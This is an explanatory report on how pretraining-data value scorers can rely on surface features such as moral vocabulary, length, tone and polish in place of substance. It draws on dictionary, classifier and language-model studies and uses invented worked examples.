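# Surface shortcuts in document value scores: moral vocabulary, length, tone and polish

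## What a document value score is and what counts as a surface shortcut

A document value score is a number that rates how strongly a text shows some value-related attribute, such as ethical conduct or safety. Researchers produce millions of these scores, usually with a language model's help, and use them to choose which web pages to train a new language model on. The score should depend on what a page reports, argues or endorses, but it can also depend on features of the writing, such as length, tone, spelling and how often words like "integrity" appear.

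Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model. During this stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, mostly web pages. Those documents shape what the finished model knows and how it tends to continue a text, so developers filter them before training begins.

Some of that filtering already concerns safety. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two other papers propose using selection for more than removing hazards, though neither offers a finished corpus. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls for data selection that favours prosocial discourse. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) would place each candidate document on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's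 map of basic human values, then keep those within a set distance of a target profile. Selection by topic, such as the filter for AI-related text in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), is different because it doesn't grade a document's values.

### From rubric to threshold

*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual method to FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 web corpus selected for educational value. Someone first has to write a rubric that defines what each score means. A large language model then scores a sample of documents, a small classifier learns to reproduce those scores, and a threshold on the classifier's output determines which documents stay.

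Projects use a small classifier to reduce cost. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with a language model would cost about 46 million dollars at Gemini Flash prices. In a German project, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter model scored 500,000 documents, and classifiers trained on those labels then scored 500 million, which is a typical ratio. The project set its threshold for educational quality at a score of 3.

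The fullest public example with a value-related score comes from Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, give each document in a sample of web text a safety score from 0 to 5, where higher means less safe, and a brief reason. To cover the whole corpus, they then scored each document with both a small classifier trained on the labelled examples and Qwen 2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model working from the same rubric. The higher of the two scores became the document's score. They then treated documents in three bands rather than applying a single cut-off. They kept documents at 0 as they were, had a language model rewrite those at 1 to 3 in an educational style, and turned those at 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

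The table condenses their rubric. Sorting the criteria into wording and subject matter is an addition; the original mixes them.

| Score | Wording that qualifies | Subject matter that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 0, safe | Respectful, with no profanity or slurs | No adult themes, violence or illegal activity |
| 1, minimally unsafe | Mild profanity or slang | Passing mention of alcohol, mild romance, stressful topics |
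| 2, slightly unsafe | Minor personal insults, sarcasm | Mild financial, legal or medical advice without a disclaimer; brief mention of politics, religion or controversy |
| 3, moderately unsafe | Insults or stereotypes about social groups, without aggression | Adult themes, moderate violence, brief mention of weapons, self-harm or crime |
| 4, clearly unsafe | Strong profanity, slurs | Extremism, conspiracy theories, detailed references to illegal acts, encouragement of self-harm |
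| 5, highly unsafe | Hate speech, threats, calls to action against people | Instructions for illegal or harmful acts, graphic illegal sexual content, disclosure of private data |

The scorer gives a text the highest level that any part of it meets, rather than adding up points, so one sentence can determine the score of a long page.

Under the left-hand column, a scorer that raises a page's score for slang is applying the rubric correctly. Whether a response to wording is an error depends on what the designers meant to measure, and here they meant to measure some wording. The right-hand column gives 3 points for a brief mention of a crime, which on a literal reading includes most court reporting. The annotation prompt in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) is more careful, instructing the annotating model to distinguish texts that endorse or teach harm from those that only depict or report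 it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) found that current curation of web corpora fails to separate harmful intent from critical or educational discussion, and that keyword methods often discard valuable context.

### Substance, surface feature, shortcut

*Substance* here means what a document reports, argues or endorses. A *surface feature* is a property of wording or form that can change while the substance stays the same. Examples are length, moral vocabulary (words that name moral qualities or judgements, such as "cruel" or "duty"), register (the kind of language used in a particular situation, such as legal prose or forum chat) and polish (correct spelling, smooth sentences and other signs of editing). A scorer takes a *shortcut* when it relies on a surface feature in place of the substance that usually comes with it.

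Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, give a formal version for language models that grade chatbot answers, and it carries over to documents with little change. Let $p(y)$ be the true standing of a text $y$ on the attribute in question, and let $R(y)$ be the scorer's verdict. Add a surface feature $f$ to get a new text $y_f$. The scorer has gone wrong if

$$R(y) \neq R(y_f) \quad \text{although} \quad p(y) = p(y_f).$$

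Other researchers use the word "surface" differently. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, had a language model apply the *Safety Pretraining* rubric to a fine-tuning dataset and described that judge as working only at the surface level. They meant that it grades what an example contains, which this report calls substance, rather than what training on the example does to a model.

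Plain mistakes also differ from shortcuts. A shortcut is a systematic tendency, and a single mistake is weak evidence of one. Among the models that Maini and colleagues tried, LLaMA 3.1-8B gave a score of 4 to a cheerful article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. Alarming words probably misled the model, since the article opens with a joke about the sun as a glowing ball sending out radiation. Qwen 2.5-1.5B gave a 3, for "illegal activity", to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, and no surface feature explains that score.

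A systematic tendency could enter at several points in the pipeline. For their small classifier, Maini and colleagues drew extra toxic examples from 4chan threads, reader comments and a set of machine-generated hate speech, while most of the safe examples were ordinary web pages. A classifier can sort much of that mixture correctly by learning to tell forum chat from web prose. Their handling of long documents could also introduce a bias, because they cut texts that exceeded the classifier's window into chunks and took the highest chunk score. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless chunks, independently of each other. A harmless one-chunk page then has a 2% chance of a bad score, while a harmless ten-chunk page has a chance of $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, purely because of its length. The German classifiers used only the first 1,024 tokens (word fragments) of a page, so everything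 later had no effect on the score.

The usual quality check would miss most of this because it measures how closely a scorer matches another model. Maini and colleagues tested their scorers against held-out labels from GPT-4o-mini, and Idahl and colleagues tested theirs against Gemini-3-Pro. If the reference model relies on a shortcut, a scorer that reproduces it does better on the test.

### Correlation and reliance

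Document value scores very often rise with a surface feature such as polish. This correlation is weak evidence of a shortcut, because good substance and careful prose tend to occur together.

Suppose a set of 100 invented documents has 50 with good substance and 50 with bad, and careful editors have polished 40 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones. A perfect scorer, which depends only on substance, gives every good document 8 and every bad one 3. The edited documents average $(40 \times 8 + 10 \times 3)/50 = 7$, and the unedited ones average $(10 \times 8 + 40 \times 3)/50 = 4$. Polish therefore predicts a three-point gap even though it has no effect on the scores. A scorer that does reward polish can also show no correlation between polish and score if the worst documents in a corpus happen to be the best edited, because the penalty for bad substance can cancel the reward for polish.

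A statistician would first try to control for substance, but that requires an independent measure of substance, which the score was supposed to provide. Human labels can serve as that measure, but they reflect any shortcuts the labelers take.

Running the scorer again doesn't reveal a shortcut either, since a shortcut can produce the same scores every time. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) had a large Qwen model score 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI for how much concern they showed about safety, rights and explainability. Five runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations above 0.99, yet the scores correlated at only 0.03 to 0.18 with the same organisations' answers to a survey on the same themes. Part of that gap comes from the organisations rather than the model. Business associations, for instance,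 came across as more worried in their public texts than in their survey answers, and Batzdorfer and Santagiustina point to genre and rhetoric as likely reasons. The study therefore doesn't establish that the scorer used a shortcut, but it does show that a scorer can be almost perfectly consistent while measuring something other than the intended quantity.

What separates correlation from reliance is an intervention: change the surface, hold the substance fixed, and score again. Then do the reverse.

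### Four passages about a nurse

Here is a small test of that kind. A nurse called Dana discovers her own dosing error. In one version she reports it:

> Dana had worked on the ward for nine years. One night she noticed she had given a man ten milligrams of morphine instead of five. She wrote ten in the chart, told the doctor everything and sat with the patient.

In another she hides it, and the telling is thick with moral vocabulary:

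> Dana had spent nine years on a ward known for its compassion, integrity and sense of duty. One night she saw that she had given a man ten milligrams of morphine instead of five. She wrote five in the chart, told the doctor nothing and let the patient sleep. She left under a sign that promised mercy, honour and justice to every patient.

Swapping the third sentences gives the remaining two passages, one where Dana is honest and the passage uses moral vocabulary, and one where Dana is dishonest and the wording is plain. All four passages have 68 words, so length can't explain a difference in their scores. The moral words describe the ward and the sign, never what Dana did.

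Suppose a scorer rates the passages for ethical conduct from 0 to 10, where higher is better, the opposite of the safety rubric. The scores are invented.

| | Plain | Moral vocabulary | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the error | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Hides the error | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 7 | |

The last column shows that honesty adds 2.5 points on average, and the bottom row shows that moral vocabulary also adds 2.5. The scorer does respond to the substance, since the honest Dana scores higher than the dishonest one in either style. But it gives six decorative words as much weight as the falsified record of an overdose, so the plain honest passage and the ornate dishonest one tie at 6.

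The tie is the practical problem for anyone filtering a corpus, because no threshold keeps both honest passages and rejects both dishonest ones. A threshold of 6 keeps the ornate cover-up, but a threshold of 7 removes both the cover-up and the plain honest account.

Moral words arguably always add some meaning, so a cover-up on a ward famous for integrity is a slightly different story from a cover-up on a ward with a view of the car park. This is a difficulty for every experiment of this type. Here, though, any effect of the moral setting would be to make the deceit look worse, which should lower the score, but the score rose by 3.

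### Scoring one text and comparing two

The nurse scorer grades each passage alone, which researchers call pointwise or absolute scoring. The alternative is to show a model two texts and ask which has more of the attribute. Pairwise answers can also yield a number for each text. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives text $i$ a hidden strength $z_i$ and sets the chance that it beats text $j$ at

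$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_j}},$$

then looks for the strengths that best fit the recorded wins and losses. Comparing every pair in a large corpus is out of the question, so anyone using this method works from a sample of pairs. Pointwise scoring needs one pass per document, and the pipeline described above relies on it.

Pointwise scores also have problems. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked open models to rate political texts from 1 to 9 and found that the answers clustered on a few numbers. Llama-3.3-70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. Agreement between models was moderate at best, even within one family. Pairwise comparison matched human judgements better than these raw scores did, but averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned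 to each, worked better still.

Surface features affect absolute scoring less than pairwise comparison, which reverses the ranking of the two methods. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of chatbot answers, noted which one a judge preferred, and rewrote the loser to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The verdict flipped in about 35% of pairwise comparisons and in about 9% of cases under absolute scoring. A second experiment used pairs of answers designed to follow their instructions equally well. Absolute scoring gave both answers identical marks 85 to 93% of the time, while pairwise judges called a tie in only 2 to 7% of cases and otherwise picked a winner with little besides style to base the choice on.

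The two results are compatible, because Licht and colleagues measured agreement with people who were also comparing pairs, and those people may share some of the models' tastes. But much of the evidence on model judges comes from pairwise tests, which probably overstate the effect of surface shortcuts when a scorer sees one document at a time. It is hard to say by how much, because a flip is counted only when the rewritten answer overtakes its rival. Pairwise tests therefore miss smaller changes in an absolute score, and even a small change can move a document across a threshold.

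### How much direct evidence exists

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit of a value-scored pretraining corpus for these shortcuts, which would test whether the score kept or rejected documents because of their wording or their substance. Part of the reason is that developers now tend not to release their filtering scripts or the results, as Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) found in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, a review of 55 technical reports on language models.

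The closest work is an audit of harm filters, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026). It tested four pretraining filters (two word lists and two toxicity classifiers) and three guardrails, the models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. All three guardrails agreed with a list of sexual words well beyond chance, with Cohen's kappas of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, including a reviewer's remark about a drag queen character modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera.

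That result is consistent with a lexical shortcut but doesn't establish one. Sexual words accompany sexual content, so a guardrail with no shortcut would also agree with the list to some degree. The 88.5% can't serve as an error rate for the web at large because the sample deliberately over-represents cases where the systems disagree. The audit also covers sentences and toxicity, where the suspect words get a text excluded. With value scores, there is also a concern that some words could get a text included.

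The rest of the evidence comes from systems similar to value scorers. Model judges are the best studied, and they work in almost the same way. A language model, sometimes the same one used to label pretraining data, applies written criteria to a text and returns a verdict. However, model judges mostly grade short answers to a known question, and web pages don't answer one. Automatic essay graders work on longer, standalone prose and can be compared with human marks, but the essays all respond to the same few tasks, so they vary far less than web pages. Moral word lists measure the right sort of attribute, but very crudely. Quality filters are the most similar to value scorers because they run the same pipeline over the same kind of pages, but they measure a different attribute. Clear, well-edited prose is arguably part of what a quality score should reward, so a preference for polish that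 would be an error in a value score may not be an error in a quality score.

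## Moral word lists tested against human labels

A dictionary baseline scores a document only by counting or weighting words from a fixed list. With a list of moral words, it can show how useful moral vocabulary alone is for scoring. Psychologists have compiled such lists for years, and several teams have compared them with labels from human readers. The less the lists agree with those labels, the more documents a scorer that relies on moral words will misjudge.

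The systems in this section detect whether a text has moral content, and sometimes what kind. They don't grade how good the text is, so they are related to document value scorers but aren't examples of them.

### How the dictionaries score a text

The word lists are based on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral intuition associated with Jonathan Haidt. The theory sorts moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each list assigns words to them.

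Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, describe and test the three most widely used dictionaries. The original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) has 325 word beginnings, such as "venerat", which expand to 591 words. The second version, MFD 2.0, has 2,104 words. Its makers listed words they thought typical of each foundation, used a language model's word vectors to find similar ones, and checked the additions by hand.

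The extended dictionary (eMFD) has about 3,270 words, with weights based on readers' highlighting rather than expert judgment. Several hundred people, each assigned one moral foundation, highlighted passages reflecting it across about a thousand news articles. A word's weight for a foundation is how often people looking for that foundation highlighted the word. For example, people looking for care highlighted "suffer" 32% of the time, so its care weight is 0.32.

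For the first two dictionaries, let $L_f$ be the list for foundation $f$, and let $w_1, \dots, w_N$ be the words of document $d$. The raw count and the length-adjusted score are

$$C_f(d) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[w_i \in L_f], \qquad S_f(d) = \frac{C_f(d)}{N}.$$

A word that belongs to several foundations adds one to each. The extended dictionary instead averages the weights $\omega_f$ of the $M$ words that match its list $L$:

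$$E_f(d) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i:\, w_i \in L} \omega_f(w_i).$$

The divisor is the number of matches, so a text whose only match is "suffer" gets a care score of 0.32 whether it has ten words or a thousand.

The four passages about Dana, the nurse who gives a wrong dose, show what counting can and can't pick up. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, a study of how to classify moral content with language models, print the 88 words that all three dictionaries share. Four of the six decorative words are among them: "compassion" (care), "duty" (authority), "justice" (fairness) and "integrity" (both fairness and sanctity). No other word in any of the passages matches. For fairness, this short shared list gives:

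| | Plain (40 words) | Moral vocabulary (63 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the error | $C = 0$, $S = 0$ | $C = 2$, $S = 0.032$ |
| Hides the error | $C = 0$, $S = 0$ | $C = 2$, $S = 0.032$ |

(These are the correct word counts; the figure of 68 words for every passage, given earlier, was wrong. Length therefore differs between the two styles, though not between the honest and dishonest versions of either.)

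The rows are identical because neither the sentence in which Dana tells the doctor everything nor the one in which she tells him nothing contains a listed word. Identical rows are acceptable in themselves, since these tools measure whether a moral concern is present, and both stories raise one. But the count in the plain column is zero, although most readers would see a moral issue in a nurse falsifying a chart, and dividing by length can't correct that error.

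The full dictionaries would match more words than the shared list, but some of the extra matches would not reflect the values in a passage. MFD 2.0 lists "nurse" as a care word, so replacing "Dana" with "the nurse" would raise the care score of all four passages.

### What goes wrong on real text

Nguyen and colleagues ran the dictionaries on 6,800 posts about family from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The number of matching words rose with post length. The correlation was 0.59 for the original dictionary, 0.72 for MFD 2.0 and 0.98 for the extended one. Counting matches with the extended dictionary is nearly the same as counting words, probably because it includes so many everyday words, such as "pocket", "drivers" and "income". Dividing the number of matches by post length removed these strong correlations.

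Dividing by length doesn't help, though, when researchers want a yes or no and treat any match as a yes. One post of about 140 words describes a sister addicted to meth who "refuses to let anyone help her". MFD 2.0 lists "refuse" under authority, so the post counts as being about authority. As with the long pages that Maini and colleagues cut into chunks, more text means more chances of a false match. If each word had a 1% chance of an accidental match, a 20-word tweet would have an 18% chance of at least one, and a 140-word post 76%. Short texts have the opposite problem, since many tweets that raise a moral concern contain no listed word.

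The choice of words also builds in assumptions about people. MFD 2.0 lists "mother" under care and "father" under authority, and posts that mention either parent scored higher on the corresponding value. This is partly because the word itself adds to the count, so a higher score may reflect the word list's assumptions rather than the values the post expresses.

Such errors can change the conclusions of a study. When Nguyen and colleagues applied MFD 2.0 to posts about family and marriage, every foundation except fairness looked prominent. When they repeated the analysis with Mformer, a set of five classifiers they trained on human labels, only loyalty stood out.

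The accuracy comparison used a held-out portion of about 87,000 labelled tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments. Its measure, the AUC, is the chance that a method scores a random text with the moral foundation higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Foundation | MFD | MFD 2.0 | eMFD | Mformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Care | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
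| Fairness | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Loyalty | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Sanctity | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

Reading for meaning may explain only part of Mformer's advantage over the dictionaries. In the same study, a simple statistical model that also ignores word order, but learns its own weights for about 12,600 ordinary words, reached an AUC of 0.75 for authority and 0.71 for sanctity, roughly halfway between the best dictionary and Mformer. Much of the signal is therefore in single words, but not mainly in the words that experts consider moral. Some of it may come from topic, because the tweets covered seven subjects, including Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo, and a word that identifies the subject can help predict the label. A classifier can therefore reach a high AUC while relying heavily on surface features.

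Mformer's advantage also varies with the material. Its AUC on news sentences was only 0.71 to 0.75. The labelled examples average 27 tokens, far fewer than most web pages contain.

A study of fairy tales gives a rough idea of how much a dictionary score reflects description rather than conduct. *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applied the extended dictionary to the sentences that mention each character in 624 tales. Female characters scored slightly higher on care, loyalty and sanctity, and male characters on fairness and authority. When the researchers scored only the event words, mostly verbs for what characters do or undergo, only the difference in loyalty remained statistically significant. This suggests that much of the original pattern came from the nouns and adjectives around the characters, but it isn't conclusive,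 because averages over fewer words are noisier.

### Moral content without moral words

The errors so far come partly from poor word lists, and a better list might avoid some of them. But people often express a moral view without using moral words, and this problem is harder to fix by improving the list.

In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) had trained annotators label 16,123 Reddit comments. The annotation instructions separate explicit from implicit moral language. Explicit language uses a word such as "loyal" or "cruel" in a moral sense, which excludes phrases like "fairly universal". Implicit language conveys a moral concern without such a word, as when a sports fan vows to support a team "forever", whether it wins 10-0 or loses 0-10. A list of loyalty words misses this example, though a human reader recognises the loyalty in it.

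The instructions also cite a 2021 study by Brendan Kennedy and others, which compared people's answers to a questionnaire about their moral concerns with their Facebook posts. People more concerned with care, fairness or purity used more of the words matching that concern, but the study found no such link for authority or loyalty. Topic models, which sort all the words in a collection into groups that tend to occur together, predicted people's concerns significantly better than moral words did.

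The study's outcome was a person's questionnaire answers, so it doesn't test whether anyone can score a single document correctly. It does suggest that the topics people choose to write about reveal more about their moral concerns than how often they use moral terms. For scoring documents, topic is closer to substance than a count of moral words, but it still leaves out what the writer endorses, since two pages on the same topic can take opposite sides.

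Existing benchmarks probably make word lists look better than they are. Moral comments are rare on Reddit, so Trager and colleagues over-sampled them, drawing about half of their comments from the top 5% by similarity to a list of moral seed words. Comments with obvious moral vocabulary are therefore far more common in the corpus than on the site. A random sample would presumably contain more of the implicit moral comments that lists miss.

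### Whether language models have the same blind spot

A language model reads whole sentences, so it could in principle recognise the fan's loyalty or the falsified chart. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) tested a similar ability on German texts in *The Moralization Corpus*. They looked for "moralizations", passages that invoke a moral value to support a demand. The demand can be explicit ("We should all stop eating meat") or implicit, as when a writer complains that women still earn less than men and leaves the reader to infer that this should change.

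The team collected 11,503 short passages from sources such as parliamentary debates, court reports and readers' letters. Every passage contained at least one word from a list of about 3,000 moral words. Only 21% of the passages were moralizations. The rest used moral words neutrally, for instance to describe a research project on child poverty. A scorer that treated any of these words as a sign of moralizing would have been wrong on about four in five passages.

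Five language models then classified the passages under seven prompts. Five people labelled 150 of the passages, and the team grouped the models' disagreements with the human majority by cause. The models most often missed a moralization because they failed to recognise a demand. Of the 51 missed demands, 43 were implicit, compared with only 47% of demands in the whole corpus, so the models had particular trouble with implicit demands. However, the 51 cases come from 35 combinations of model and prompt applied to the same passages, so a few difficult passages could account for many of them.

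Across all combinations, there were 85 misses and 729 false alarms. Many of the false alarms occurred when words like "duty" or "responsibility" appeared in a description or a quotation. A word list makes the same mistake, so these false alarms are better evidence of a lexical shortcut than the misses are.

Even so, some of the labels are debatable. One passage that Becker and colleagues classify as neutral accuses the politicians behind the world wars of "breathtaking recklessness". It doesn't meet their definition because it makes no demand, but few readers would call it free of moral judgement. In 12 of the 150 passages, at least 80% of the models' verdicts disagreed with those of at least 80% of the people, and the team judged 10 of these passages to be borderline.

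The density of moral vocabulary is weaker evidence that the models relied on it. Of the 31 passages that nearly all models and people called moralizations, 28 had at least five moral words or phrases, compared with 9 of the 36 that nearly all called neutral. Because people gave the same answers as the models, these figures can't show that the models relied on vocabulary more than the people did.

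The design also excludes passages with no listed word from the corpus, so the test doesn't cover moralizing in entirely plain language, where a word list does worst.

### Why studies disagree about missed content

Other studies disagree on whether language models under-detect moral content. *The Moral Gap* (2025) found that they do. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025), a Bayesian evaluation, found that they have higher recall than human annotators, meaning they catch more of the moral content present. Differences in models, prompts or human labels could each produce this disagreement.

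Trager and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, on their Reddit comments. They report F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly) and runs from 0 to 1. With five examples in the prompt and a separate question for each foundation, Llama scored 0.20 for authority and Ministral scored 0.00, so Ministral found almost none of the real cases. BERT, an older and much smaller model, reached 0.40 after training on the human labels.

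Changing only the prompt can matter as much. When Ministral judged all the categories together, its score for authority rose from 0.00 to 0.25. Chen and colleagues also got clearly better results from GPT-4o-mini by asking about all five foundations at once than by asking about each separately. They think answering for one foundation helps with the others, because moral concerns tend to occur together. In the German study, Claude 3.5 Haiku classified 39% of the test passages correctly with a minimal prompt and 71% with one that defined the task in detail and asked for an explanation.

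The human labels may matter most, because they determine what counts as a miss. If one annotator in three sees care in a comment and the model doesn't, the model has missed something under a rule that accepts any single annotator's label, but not under majority vote. Both rules have been applied to the same Reddit corpus. Nguyen and colleagues chose the single-annotator rule because they expected people to overlook moral content more often than to imagine it. Under that rule, 26.5% of the comments are labeled as involving care and 11.1% as involving loyalty. Under the majority rule of Trager and colleagues, the shares are about 12% and under 4%. A model that flagged care in 20% of comments would therefore seem to flag too few under the first rule and too many under the second.

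The labels also depend on the annotators' expertise. Of the 150 German passages, student annotators labeled 23 to 24% as containing moralizations, experts 38% on average, and the models 59%. When three experts reviewed test passages that earlier annotators had marked as neutral, they reclassified 278 of them.

The evidence is therefore mixed on whether language models under-detect moral content. For document scoring, the more useful finding is that the German models made both of the errors that a word list makes, though less often than a bare list would. They reacted to moral words in neutral text and missed some implicit concerns. None of these models is among the strongest of 2026, but developers often choose cheap models for labelling at scale, as Maini and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini.

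### Adding a word list to a language model

Chen and colleagues found that adding a moral lexicon to GPT-4o-mini's prompt brought no significant improvement over the plain prompt. They were testing whether dictionaries and language models make different mistakes, in which case combining them should help. They put the 88 shared words into the prompt and told the model to take them into account. They also built a revised list of 99 words, adding those that tended to appear in sentences where MFD 2.0 was right and the model was wrong, and removing those with the opposite pattern. The lexicons probably didn't help because the model had already learned which words are moral.

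A third method kept the two scores separate and averaged them:

$$u = \lambda\, u_{\text{words}} + (1 - \lambda)\, u_{\text{model}}.$$

Here $u_{\text{model}}$ is the language model's probability that the foundation is present, and $u_{\text{words}}$ is the probability from a statistical model whose only input is which MFD 2.0 words occur. The researchers used the human labels to fit a weight for each word and chose $\lambda$ to give the best AUC.

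Many words that experts had assigned to a foundation in the dictionary have slightly negative fitted weights, including "nurses", "charitable" and "healer" for care and "father" for authority. For fairness, "steal" has a strongly positive weight (1.40) but "stealing" has a negative one (−0.29). No theory of morality predicts that difference, so it probably comes from chance patterns in the training texts.

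Adding one decorative word can change a combined score more than half as much as a complete reversal by the language model. For care, $\lambda$ is 0.611, and a text with no listed words starts at $u_{\text{words}} = 0.30$. Adding "compassion", which has a weight of 1.42, raises $u_{\text{words}}$ to 0.63 and the combined score by about 0.21, whether Dana reports her mistake or hides it. The combined score would rise by 0.39 if the language model went from certain that care is absent to certain that it is present.

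## How much of a model's score simple text measures predict

Word lists agree only loosely with human labels, but they might agree closely with a language model, because a model that relies on moral vocabulary would make many of the same mistakes as a list. One way to test this is to measure a few surface features of every document, calculate how much of the model's score they predict, and check whether selecting by those features would give the same documents as selecting by the score.

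No one has published an audit of a value-scored corpus, so the closest results come from studies of language models that grade earnings calls, journal abstracts and short stories, and of the scorers that developers use to train chatbots.

### Setting up the regression

Five measures cover the likeliest shortcuts: moral-word rate, sentiment, length, readability and error rate. The moral-word rate is the length-adjusted count from the moral dictionaries. Sentiment dictionaries work the same way with lists of positive and negative words, and a common formula is

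$$\text{tone} = \frac{\text{positive words} - \text{negative words}}{\text{all words}}.$$

VADER, a widely used tool from 2014, adds rules for context such as negation and gives a result between −1 and 1.

Length usually enters as a logarithm, so that going from 100 to 200 words counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. For readability, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

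$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59.$$

A readability score based only on sentence and word length rates nonsense as easy reading if the words and sentences are short. The error rate (spelling and grammar mistakes per 100 words) is the closest simple measure of polish, but it doesn't distinguish a graceful sentence from a clumsy one that has no mistakes.

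An ordinary program should do this counting, not a language model. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) asked seven models what share of the words in a transcript were specific terms such as names, dates and amounts. Two gave a total word count of about a tenth of the true figure, and another gave more than twice the true figure.

A regression then finds the weights $b_1, \dots, b_k$ that best predict the score $y$ from the measures $x_1, \dots, x_k$. The explained variance, $R^2$, compares the errors of the prediction $\hat{y}$ with the errors from guessing the average score $\bar{y}$ every time:

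$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + \dots + b_k x_k, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}.$$

The $R^2$ should come from held-out documents, because on the documents used to fit the weights it can't fall when a researcher adds another measure, even a useless one. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) extracts 33 measures from each assignment: 32 linguistic features and word count. If someone regressed the scores of 200 documents on 33 columns of random numbers, the in-sample $R^2$ would average about 0.17, even though the same weights would predict nothing on new documents.

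Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a value score correlates 0.50 with moral-word rate and 0.40 with log length, and the two measures correlate 0.20 with each other. Then

$$R^2 = \frac{0.50^2 + 0.40^2 - 2(0.50)(0.40)(0.20)}{1 - 0.20^2} = \frac{0.33}{0.96} \approx 0.34.$$

Document length and the number of moral words per hundred together account for about a third (0.34) of the variation in the score, so the prediction they produce correlates $\sqrt{0.34} \approx 0.59$ with it. The share is smaller than 0.41, the sum of the two squared correlations, because longer documents in this corpus also tend to have more moral words per hundred, so the two measures partly overlap.

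### Which documents each method keeps

A developer who filters a corpus cares more about which documents pass the threshold than about the whole range of scores. To test the surface prediction for this use, the developer can select the same number of documents by the model's score and by the surface prediction, then count how many appear in both sets.

This overlap depends heavily on the threshold. If the score and the prediction both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.59, keeping the top half of the corpus gives an overlap of about 70%, compared with 50% by chance. Keeping the top tenth gives about 38%, compared with 10% by chance. The two lists of kept documents look much less alike at the stricter threshold, even though the correlation is the same and the overlap is still far above chance.

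If real scores don't follow a bell curve, correlation can be even less informative. For example, two scorers could rank 1,000 documents identically, except that each orders the same best 100 at random. Their rank correlation would be about 0.999. A developer who keeps the top 100 would get the same documents from either scorer, but if the developer keeps only the top 10, the two selections would share one document on average.

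Quality filters overlap heavily in some cases and little in others. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared two classifiers on one snapshot of the web, one trained to recognise educational text and the other informative text. Only 368 websites appeared in both classifiers' top 1,000. The educational classifier's top sites included Britannica, while the other classifier selected more from LiveJournal and a fan fiction site. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) found high agreement between a quality classifier and perplexity, a much simpler score that measures how poorly a small language model predicts a text. The two agreed well on which documents were clearly good or bad, but most web pages in that corpus were of medium quality, so a threshold in the middle could still produce a lot of disagreement.

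### Adding a human rating of substance

A human rating of each document's substance helps distinguish a shortcut from a harmless correlation, which neither $R^2$ nor overlap can do. Suppose the rating correlates 0.70 with the model's score, 0.60 with moral-word rate and 0.20 with log length. The table shows how adding the rating changes the regression. Each coefficient is the change in the score, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation change in its predictor while the others stay the same.

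| | Surface measures only | With human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Moral-word rate | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Log length | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Human rating of substance | | 0.59 |
| $R^2$ | 0.34 | 0.57 |

Most of the coefficient on moral-word rate disappears, which suggests that it predicted the score mainly because documents with better substance used more moral words. Most of the coefficient on length remains, so among documents that people rate equally, this scorer gives longer ones higher scores, which is consistent with a length shortcut.

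The human rating alone would give an $R^2$ of 0.49, so the surface measures add only 0.08, compared with the 0.34 they reach alone. The difference is variation that surface and substance predict equally well, and we can't tell from the regression which of them the scorer used for it.

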